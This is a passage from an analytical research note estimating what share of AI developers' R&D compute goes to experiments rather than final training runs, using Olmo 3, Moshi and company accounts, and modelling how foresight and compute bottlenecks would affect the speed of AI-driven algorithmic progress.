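If all of it was information gathering, the figure would be 84%. The true figure is somewhere in between, because some of those hours were spent filtering prompts. Electricity is also an imperfect measure of compute. The AMD chips are an older design and probably did less arithmetic per unit of electricity than the H100s, so counting FLOP instead would give data generation less weight and raise the 68% somewhat.

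Some of the 2,757 tonnes may have come from work that would be needed even with perfect foresight, such as tests that readers of the Olmo 3 paper would expect to see. Morrison and colleagues don't list this work separately, so 68% could also be a little too high.

For Moshi, it is unclear whether foresight could remove the 11% of compute used for ablations and safety analyses. Kyutai ran these partly to justify its design choices in a scientific paper and partly to prepare the model for release. If reviewers and users would accept a forecast instead of real runs, foresight could remove everything except final training, about 96% of the compute. Otherwise, it could remove the 71% for design and tuning and the 14% for debugging and failures, 85% in total.

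The Moshi figures leave out the compute for collecting, processing and storing data. Kyutai fine-tuned the main model on 20,000 hours of synthetic speech, which a developer with foresight would still have needed to generate. Counting that compute would lower both ends of the range, though nobody has published by how much. A much smaller correction would raise them. Across all the logged runs, about 10% of compute went on checking the model's performance during training. Foresight would make those checks unnecessary in the final runs too, but this would save less than half a per cent of the total because final training is such a small part of the project.

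By these counts, foresight would have removed about two-thirds or somewhat more of the energy used for Olmo 3, and at least five-sixths of the compute used for Moshi. The gap between the two projects is smaller than their multipliers, 5.6 and more than 25, might suggest. But the remainder, which limits the saving, is about a third of the total for Olmo 3 and between a twenty-fifth and a seventh for Moshi.

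### Experiments that serve more than one model

A compute log covers a fixed period, so it leaves out earlier work that contributed to the model. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that it's hard to say where a project begins at an institute that has built language models before, because the new project draws on the old ones. They think Moshi's development share is so high partly because Kyutai was new. Moshi's log includes exploratory work that an established lab would have done in an earlier project. But Kyutai hired experienced researchers, who presumably learned some of what they knew from experiments at other employers, and the log doesn't include those experiments.

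The Olmo logs give a rough idea of how much this matters within one family of models. If we count all the compute in the 2025 study, including the older models' final runs, as development compute for Olmo 3, its development share rises from 82% to 85%. The change is small because development compute grew tenfold between the two studies, from 680,000 GPU-hours to 6.85 million.

Lessons also pass forward, and there the effect is larger. Much of what the Olmo team learned about midtraining data or reward design will presumably help with its next models, so charging all of it to Olmo 3 is too harsh. Let f be the fraction of each project's development compute that we charge to the next project. Olmo 3 then carries

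(1 − f) × 6.85 million + f × 0.68 million

If f is one half, this is about 3.8 million GPU-hours, and the development share falls from 82% to 72%. The result depends heavily on growth in development compute. If both projects had used the same amount, Olmo 3 would have passed on as much as it inherited and the share wouldn't have changed. When a developer's experiments grow quickly, the development compute logged for any single model will be more than that model needed.

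Compute logs leave out the largest share of the earlier research that both teams relied on. Both started from the transformer, published scaling laws and optimisers that others had tested, and the experiments behind those were run at many companies and universities over many years. A developer that had to repeat them all would have a much higher development share than either Olmo 3 or Moshi. Helium's 15.5% already reflects the benefit of this work, and the main model's 3.9% for pretraining may be closer to what a developer faces when the published literature can't help much.

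How to divide experiments between models matters most to someone who wants to know how much compute one model took, such as a regulator or a competitor planning to copy it. It matters less for estimating the savings from foresight. A developer that knew every result in advance could skip all of this year's experiments, whichever model they were for, so its compute for the whole year is a better guide to those savings than the log of any one model.

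## Estimates from company spending: OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Company accounts cover everything a developer did in a year, so nobody has to divide the experiments between models. But they are much less detailed than the logs from Olmo 3 and Moshi. A company that reports its spending on compute usually gives one figure for research and development and doesn't say how much of it went to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the final runs from outside and compares it with the reported total:

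final-run share = estimated cost of final training runs ÷ reported R&D compute spending

Epoch AI did this first for OpenAI's spending in 2024, followed by Denain and Wu for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that held initial public offerings (IPOs) in Hong Kong in January 2026. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it requires the company to publish detailed accounts. MiniMax makes language and video models, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM language models.

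### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's total comes from documents that it showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, which would make research spending $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, $5 billion.

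A company pays for a training run some months before it releases the model. Epoch AI therefore matched OpenAI's 2024 spending to models that the company released or announced about a quarter later, from April 2024 to March 2025. The main ones were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, an early version of the reasoning model o3, and the video model Sora Turbo.

For most of these, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP of the final run and converted them to dollars. It put GPT-4o at between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour:

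GPU-hours = 2 × 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 22.5 million

cost ≈ 22.5 million × $2 ≈ $45 million

The answer depends heavily on the last two assumptions. The same FLOP would cost $112 million at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, and $24 million at 35% and $1.50.

Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used for GPT-4.5 than about its FLOP count, some of it from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges is about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, for a cost of roughly $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, the cost could easily have been anywhere from $200 million to $750 million.

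Epoch AI estimated that all the final runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of R&D compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of that. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few months later, it would have fallen outside the window and the same method would have given a share of about 2%. The share for a single year therefore depends heavily on when the largest run happened, and 9.6% is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

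### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu took MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D compute spending from the companies' IPO documents and again assumed a lag of one quarter between spending and release. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders know more about the size of each run than they do for OpenAI. Where a company released a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu counted the base model's compute only once.

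They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. Each round used one price for all of a company's models and one utilisation for each type of training, because they thought these depended more on the market and the period than on the model. Errors in price or utilisation therefore don't cancel out across models. If the real price was twice the assumed one, every final run cost twice as much as estimated, and the final-run share doubles.

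The last two rows of the table follow from the published shares.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| Release dates of models counted | April 2024 – March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
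| Cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used 77% to 90% of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. Morrison and colleagues measured a similar share, 82%, for Olmo 3.

### How far the percentages could move

The 9.6% figure for OpenAI assumes that the company spread the cost of its research compute over two years. If it used three years, it spent $3 billion on research compute in 2024, and the final-run share falls to 8%. Over four years, the share falls to about 7%. If the $1 billion was all that OpenAI spent on research compute that year, the share rises to 12%. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, though Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right, given OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion that year and its reported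 losses. With any of these changes, final runs would still be a small part of the spending.

MiniMax's 22.6% share depends mostly on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute in 2025, but it is more than half of the $32 million implied by the 22.6% share. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

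That calculation leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total, so 12.2% is too low for the rest of the company. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. If it also used 32.7% of the R&D compute, final runs would make up about 18% of the R&D compute for everything else.

Sources also disagree on MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending, citing the prospectus, gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024 or if the two figures count different things. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the missing quarter, the final-run share is about 17%.

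For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million in the first half of 2025. That leaves only $33 million for the half-year before, so 85% of the $216 million falls in the last six months of the period. When spending rises that fast, the result depends heavily on the choice of a one-quarter delay, because some of the money in those last months must have gone to models that Z.ai released after September. The $216 million covers only what Z.ai paid to outside compute providers. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and including that would lower the 12.3%.

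It is also unclear what utilisation Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. Their main text gives 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. The newsletter copy of the article has the same two ranges, so it doesn't show which one they used. The appendix describes the simulation itself, so the lower range is perhaps more likely.

The middle of the higher range is 10% and the middle of the lower one is about 3%, so each FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the lower range. Switching from the higher range to the lower raises a model's cost by only about 5% if reinforcement learning took 1% of its FLOP, but by about 44% if it took 10%. In the 10% case, Z.ai's 12.3% could become about 18% if Denain and Wu used the higher range and the lower is correct, or about 8.5% if they used the lower range and the higher is correct.

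### What the rest of the money paid for

Perfect foresight wouldn't remove the whole development share, because some of it is construction compute, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data for training a successor model. Denain and Wu include scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models in the development share, but no company has published the amounts.

Olmo 3 gives some idea of the size of the correction. Data generation caused about 17% of the project's electricity emissions. If OpenAI had used the same proportion of its 2024 R&D compute to generate data that its models learned from, its information-gathering share would have been about 74%, compared with a development share of 90%. OpenAI's actual proportion could have been well above or below 17%.

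Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the OpenAI estimate under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year, including the $1.8 billion for users and about $4.5 billion for R&D other than final runs. The heading is true only if experiments made up at least three-quarters of that $4.5 billion, which is plausible but not established by the reported figures.

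Spending on coding agents, a newer part of R&D, is even harder to classify as experiments or final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), this spending by OpenAI's researchers doubles roughly every month. An agent that writes the code for an experiment uses compute without running the experiment or training the next model. A developer with perfect foresight wouldn't need that code, but would still need code for the final run. If agents take up a growing share of the R&D budget, dividing it into experiments and final runs will become less accurate.

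The shares would also be higher if they measured FLOP instead of money. Suppose final runs reach 30% utilisation and everything else reaches 15%. Each dollar of final training then performs twice as many FLOP, and OpenAI's 9.6% becomes

(9.6 × 2) ÷ (9.6 × 2 + 90.4) ≈ 17.5%

On the same assumption, Z.ai's share rises to about 22% and MiniMax's to about 37%. Money or GPU-hours are more useful than FLOP for estimating what foresight could save, because skipping an experiment frees the chip time it would have taken, even if it would have used the chips inefficiently.

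### Companies that can copy

A company behind the leaders comes closest to having foresight, because it can read published papers, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on that model's outputs. Even learning that something is possible helps, because the company can stop looking elsewhere. Denain and Wu reason that such a company should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute than a leading company's do.

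MiniMax fits this prediction. It spent $3.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar of final training, about a third of OpenAI's $9.40. It also seems to have copied on a large scale. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which MiniMax could use as training data.

Z.ai doesn't fit, since its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. There is weak evidence that Z.ai learned from Claude too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

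Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the estimates are too uncertain to rank the companies reliably. The interval for MiniMax without Hailuo includes the central estimates for both OpenAI and Z.ai. Comparing that MiniMax estimate with OpenAI's is also not quite fair, because OpenAI's total still includes Sora Turbo.

The test would have another weakness even with more companies, because copying can reduce spending on the final run as well as on experiments. Suppose a leader spends 9 units on experiments and 1 on its final run. A follower skips two-thirds of the experiments and, by training on the leader's outputs, needs a final run only a third as large. It spends 3 units on experiments and 0.33 on the final run. The final run's share is 10% for both companies, even though copying has saved the follower two-thirds of the whole budget.

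This seems to happen in practice. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. It also tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can make a developer several times more compute-efficient. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic's chips generated them, so that work wouldn't appear as R&D compute in MiniMax's accounts.

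In the same essay, Epoch AI argues that copying can't remove the need for experiments, because MiniMax and Z.ai have continued to spend on them. Their spending shows that copying hasn't removed the need entirely, but not how much the two companies saved, because nobody knows what they would have spent with no leader to learn from. Some of the spending may also have gone to new ideas. Epoch AI points out that companies with little compute have a strong reason to look for methods that save it, and that DeepSeek has developed several.

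Knowing that a method works is also much less useful than knowing how to make it work. A small academic team with only limited public information took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A follower in that position still has to run many of the leader's experiments. Moshi is in some ways a better test of what earlier knowledge saves, because a single team built both its familiar and its unfamiliar parts.

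### Newer accounts

Denain and Wu expected that IPOs by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic might soon allow similar estimates for larger companies. By November 2026, Anthropic had published detailed accounts, but they don't break down its compute in the way required for such an estimate.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares, is dated 26 October. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After also subtracting up to $640 million for free access to Claude, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single,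 shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how much goes to training and how much to research.

The table shows this alongside the other totals. Its percentages for OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai are calculated from the dollar figures.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
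| OpenAI, 2025 | not given separately | not given separately | roughly half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free use | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

None of these figures separates experiments from final runs. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from press reports about projections made late that year, and Epoch AI inferred the serving cost from a reported profit margin.

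Epoch AI's method would be difficult to apply to Anthropic even with a reliable total. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but doesn't say in what proportions, so no single peak speed or hourly price applies. Its prices also vary with contract length. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to an updated filing cited in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Of that, $5 billion went to short-term capacity, which Anthropic called significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements. If a company rented short-term chips mainly to serve customers and used its cheaper chips for research, a dollar of R&D spending would buy more GPU-hours than the average price suggests.

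OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), and has since postponed the listing to 2027, so it hasn't had to publish its accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited results for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. They show total costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

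That is consistent with a separate estimate of OpenAI's compute budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which would have been about $17 billion. If half of that went to R&D, the amount would be close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. If all of OpenAI's final runs for 2025 had cost no more than the previous year's $480 million, their share of R&D compute would have fallen to about 5%. But OpenAI released many other models in that period, and Epoch AI hasn't published a total for their final runs.

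SpaceX, which held its IPO in June 2026, owns the AI developer SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had computing power equivalent to about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a third as much as OpenAI. This estimate is again a single total for research, training and serving.

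## How much faster foresight could make AI development

Foresight would speed up development because a developer could use the compute it saves to build more models. Let f be the fraction of R&D compute that gathers information, and q the fraction of that work that foresight removes. Each successor then takes only 1 − qf of the compute it used to take, so the number of successors that the same chips can build rises by a factor of

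speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − qf)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it gets faster. With perfect foresight, q is 1 and the speedup is 1 divided by the construction share.

| Information-gathering share (f) | Where a share like this comes from | Speedup if foresight removes all of it | Speedup if foresight removes half |
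|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Close to the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.68 | Olmo 3, with data generation as construction | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.82 | Olmo 3, all development compute | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | OpenAI in 2024, everything outside final runs | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.96 | Moshi, everything outside final training | 25 | 1.9 |

The ceilings in the last two rows are probably too high, because they assume that all work outside the final runs was information gathering. If synthetic data is counted as construction, in the same proportion as for Olmo 3, OpenAI's f falls to about 0.74 and its ceiling to 3.8. If Kyutai's ablations and safety analyses are treated as unavoidable, the ceiling for Moshi falls to 6.7.

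Foresight that removes half of the experiments less than doubles the output, however large f is. When the maximum speedup is high, getting close to it takes almost perfect foresight. At f = 0.96, removing 90% of the information gathering gives a speedup of 7.4, and removing 99% gives 20. In the best result on TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half of the expert's compute. If that carried over to a whole project, the speedup would be about 1.9 at f = 0.82.

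The ceiling is also very sensitive to the construction share when that share is small. An increase from 50% to 51% barely changes the ceiling, but an increase from 4% to 5% lowers it from 25 to 20, and a decrease from 4% to 3% raises it to 33. If GPT-4.5 had been released later, OpenAI's final-run share would have been about 2%, and its ceiling would have been 50 instead of 10, with no change in its experiments.

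### What the freed compute could buy

The formula gives the number of successor models, but producing five times as many equally good models doesn't make AI progress five times faster. A developer would probably use the freed compute to train a larger model. At f = 0.82, perfect foresight would allow a final run 5.6 times as large.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold. By that rough estimate, a run 5.6 times as large would add about 11 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. But the gain comes only once. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the developer would reach the larger run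 a little over a year early and would then need more chips or better algorithms to go further.

Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the compute needed for both experiments and construction. If a discovery halves the compute for every run, f stays the same, and the gain from the discovery multiplies the gain from foresight. A developer with perfect foresight at f = 0.82 could then build about 11 times as many successors as before. Checking ideas would no longer take compute, so the rate of such discoveries would depend on how fast people or AI systems came up with ideas.

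Recent events at OpenAI suggest that developers quickly put freed compute to other uses. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models offset about 85% of that decline.

### Training takes time

Training a successor also takes calendar time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a leading model's training run takes about three months and that leading models come out one to two years apart. If the run still took three months, a developer that skipped everything else could release models only four to eight times as often, even with enough compute for more. It could shorten the run by spreading it over the chips that its experiments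 had used. But training updates have to happen in order, so extra chips help only as long as they can share the work of each update.

Davidson, who also wrote this note, asked how much this would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. He started with a simple growth model in which software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He is very unsure of that number, which could be two or could be more than ten.

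With retraining, the pace of progress can double only if training runs also become twice as fast. A developer can use one more software doubling to train an equally good model on half the compute, instead of a better model on the same compute. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, retraining would raise that to two.

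Davidson's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. It starts with an AI researcher that took 100 days and 10^29 FLOP to train, at a time when algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every month, about ten times faster than when he wrote. Half of the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. The table gives the months until capabilities become infinite in the equations, though real systems would reach some limit first.

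| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Acceleration takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson attributes the gap between his two analyses to how long runs are when AI takes over research. In the theoretical analysis, he assumes that developers have gradually shortened their runs as progress sped up. In the spreadsheet, he assumes that they haven't. The longer delay therefore applies if automation comes suddenly.

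In the spreadsheet model, perfect foresight would only double the rate of training, by moving the half of the compute that searches for algorithms to retraining. Davidson leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. These could make progress faster than the table suggests.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

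So far, q has been an assumption. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is largely about how high it could go, and economists have a formula for questions of this kind, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute for research, and L is the amount of thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. The weight α says how much compute matters relative to thinking, and ρ says how easily one can replace the other. All three quantities start at 1, today's level. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K still at 1 the pace can never rise above

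ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

Davidson sets α to 0.5. However, if companies divide their budgets sensibly, α roughly equals compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries, which suggests a value nearer two-thirds. The choice between these values makes a large difference to the ceiling.

| ρ | Fastest possible pace, α = 1/2 | Fastest possible pace, α = 2/3 |
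|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 8 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 0 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Epoch AI bases its case for a low ceiling on a value of ρ from elsewhere in the economy. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to ρ = −0.4, and Epoch AI argues that with a value like that, software-driven acceleration would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI also says that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, so almost all of them imply a ceiling.

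In a reply in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson doubts that the borrowed estimates of ρ apply. Economists measure ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs, and ρ comes out closer to zero. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

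He also points out that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if everyone there were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. That is as much as an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could achieve at ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, so either the eight overrated talent or Epoch AI's ceiling is too low, and eight guesses are too few to tell which.

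Better algorithms allow more experiments, but sceptics can argue that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that the number of those would stay the same because the largest runs grow too. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The number of such experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the number of researchers also grew over those years and may have made up for part of the loss.

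Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute makes little difference until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, and defines it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. He bases his range for ρ mainly on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is also hard to believe. He formed that view by listing what unlimited thinkers could do and by talking to AI researchers. Someone who found a ceiling of 8 plausible would have no reason to reject the economic estimates. If α is 2/3, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 is about 8, so Davidson would have to put ρ closer to zero to keep his conclusion.

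### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace compute inside AI companies. They collected headcounts, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, one per company per year. They report σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Thinking can replace compute without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a point if σ is below 1.

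Their first estimate is 2.58, well above 1. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could do researchers' work.

The second estimate is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

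The two estimates differ because of one assumption about what research needs. The first treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the latest models. The second assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest runs, and counts how many a company can afford:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace experiments.

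The x in this formula measures how much researchers can learn from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the size gives the same answer, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, which they say would be right if AI systems were no better than people at extrapolating. But foresight consists largely of raising x, and with perfect foresight x would have no limit. If AI systems became steadily better at extrapolating, they could run more experiments on the same chips. The second estimate could then be right about human researchers in 2024 and still give too low a ceiling for AI systems.

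The data have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that everything outside OpenAI's final training runs used about nine times as much compute as the runs themselves. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but it rose from 0.7 to 4.6 between Olmo generations at the Allen Institute for AI, the only developer with two detailed logs. Whitfill and Wu say that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

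The assumption also means that training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, so its very close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98) is weaker evidence than it looks. The first estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They call the results qualitatively similar, but the first is above 1 and the second is below it. At α = 0.5, an estimate of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's pace.

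### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes both Whitfill and Wu, avoid having to choose a formula for how thinking and compute combine. They look for the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without more people or chips. It happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
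- how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable
- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is the 6.5 points on the capabilities index mentioned above, so the second must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means one more point on the index must make research at least about 15% more productive.

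Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since coding agents first appeared. Over 16 points, gains of 9% compound to a factor of four, whereas gains of 15% would have compounded to roughly ten. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point.

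The result depends on the first number as much as on the second. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the first number is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's self-reported gains would then be large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains in METR's survey would be too small. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would push the threshold back up.

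In this calculation, compute bottlenecks lower the second number over time. If experiments are a bottleneck, each new point of capability adds less to research than the one before. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

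Even with perfect foresight, a developer might lack the compute to use the best algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed larger runs than the developer had compute for. Foresight would let the developer identify the best algorithm for a run 100 times larger than any it could do, but the developer couldn't use it. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods for large runs because companies wanted them, and that a developer with limited compute might find methods for small runs instead.

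Compute can also grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy lead to explosive growth within six years, compared with months in Davidson's spreadsheet. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation spreads fast enough.

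Forecasters METR consulted in 2025 expected less. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave an 8% chance.

### The compute that thinking takes

The foresight of AI researchers takes compute too. Let t be the compute they spend on thinking for each successor, as a fraction of the total that a successor used to take:

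speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − qf + t)

At f = 0.82, perfect foresight gives a speedup of 4.3 instead of 5.6 if it uses 5% of the old compute total, and 2.8 if it uses 18%. At f = 0.96, foresight that uses 4% halves the speedup from 25 to 12.5. If t is larger than qf, the developer would do better to run the experiments.

Companies' spending on AI researchers is growing quickly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. The research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost nothing in February and about $150 in June. He suspects the later jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

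If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, or about $340 million a year for every 1,000 researchers. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 goes to R&D, the agents of 1,000 researchers account for at least 1.4% of the R&D share at customer prices. The true average could be much higher if a few people use far more than $7,000, but OpenAI's actual cost is lower than the customer price.

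OpenAI's July announcement of *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't be more than 100%, so it must have been below 1% in January. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the share itself.

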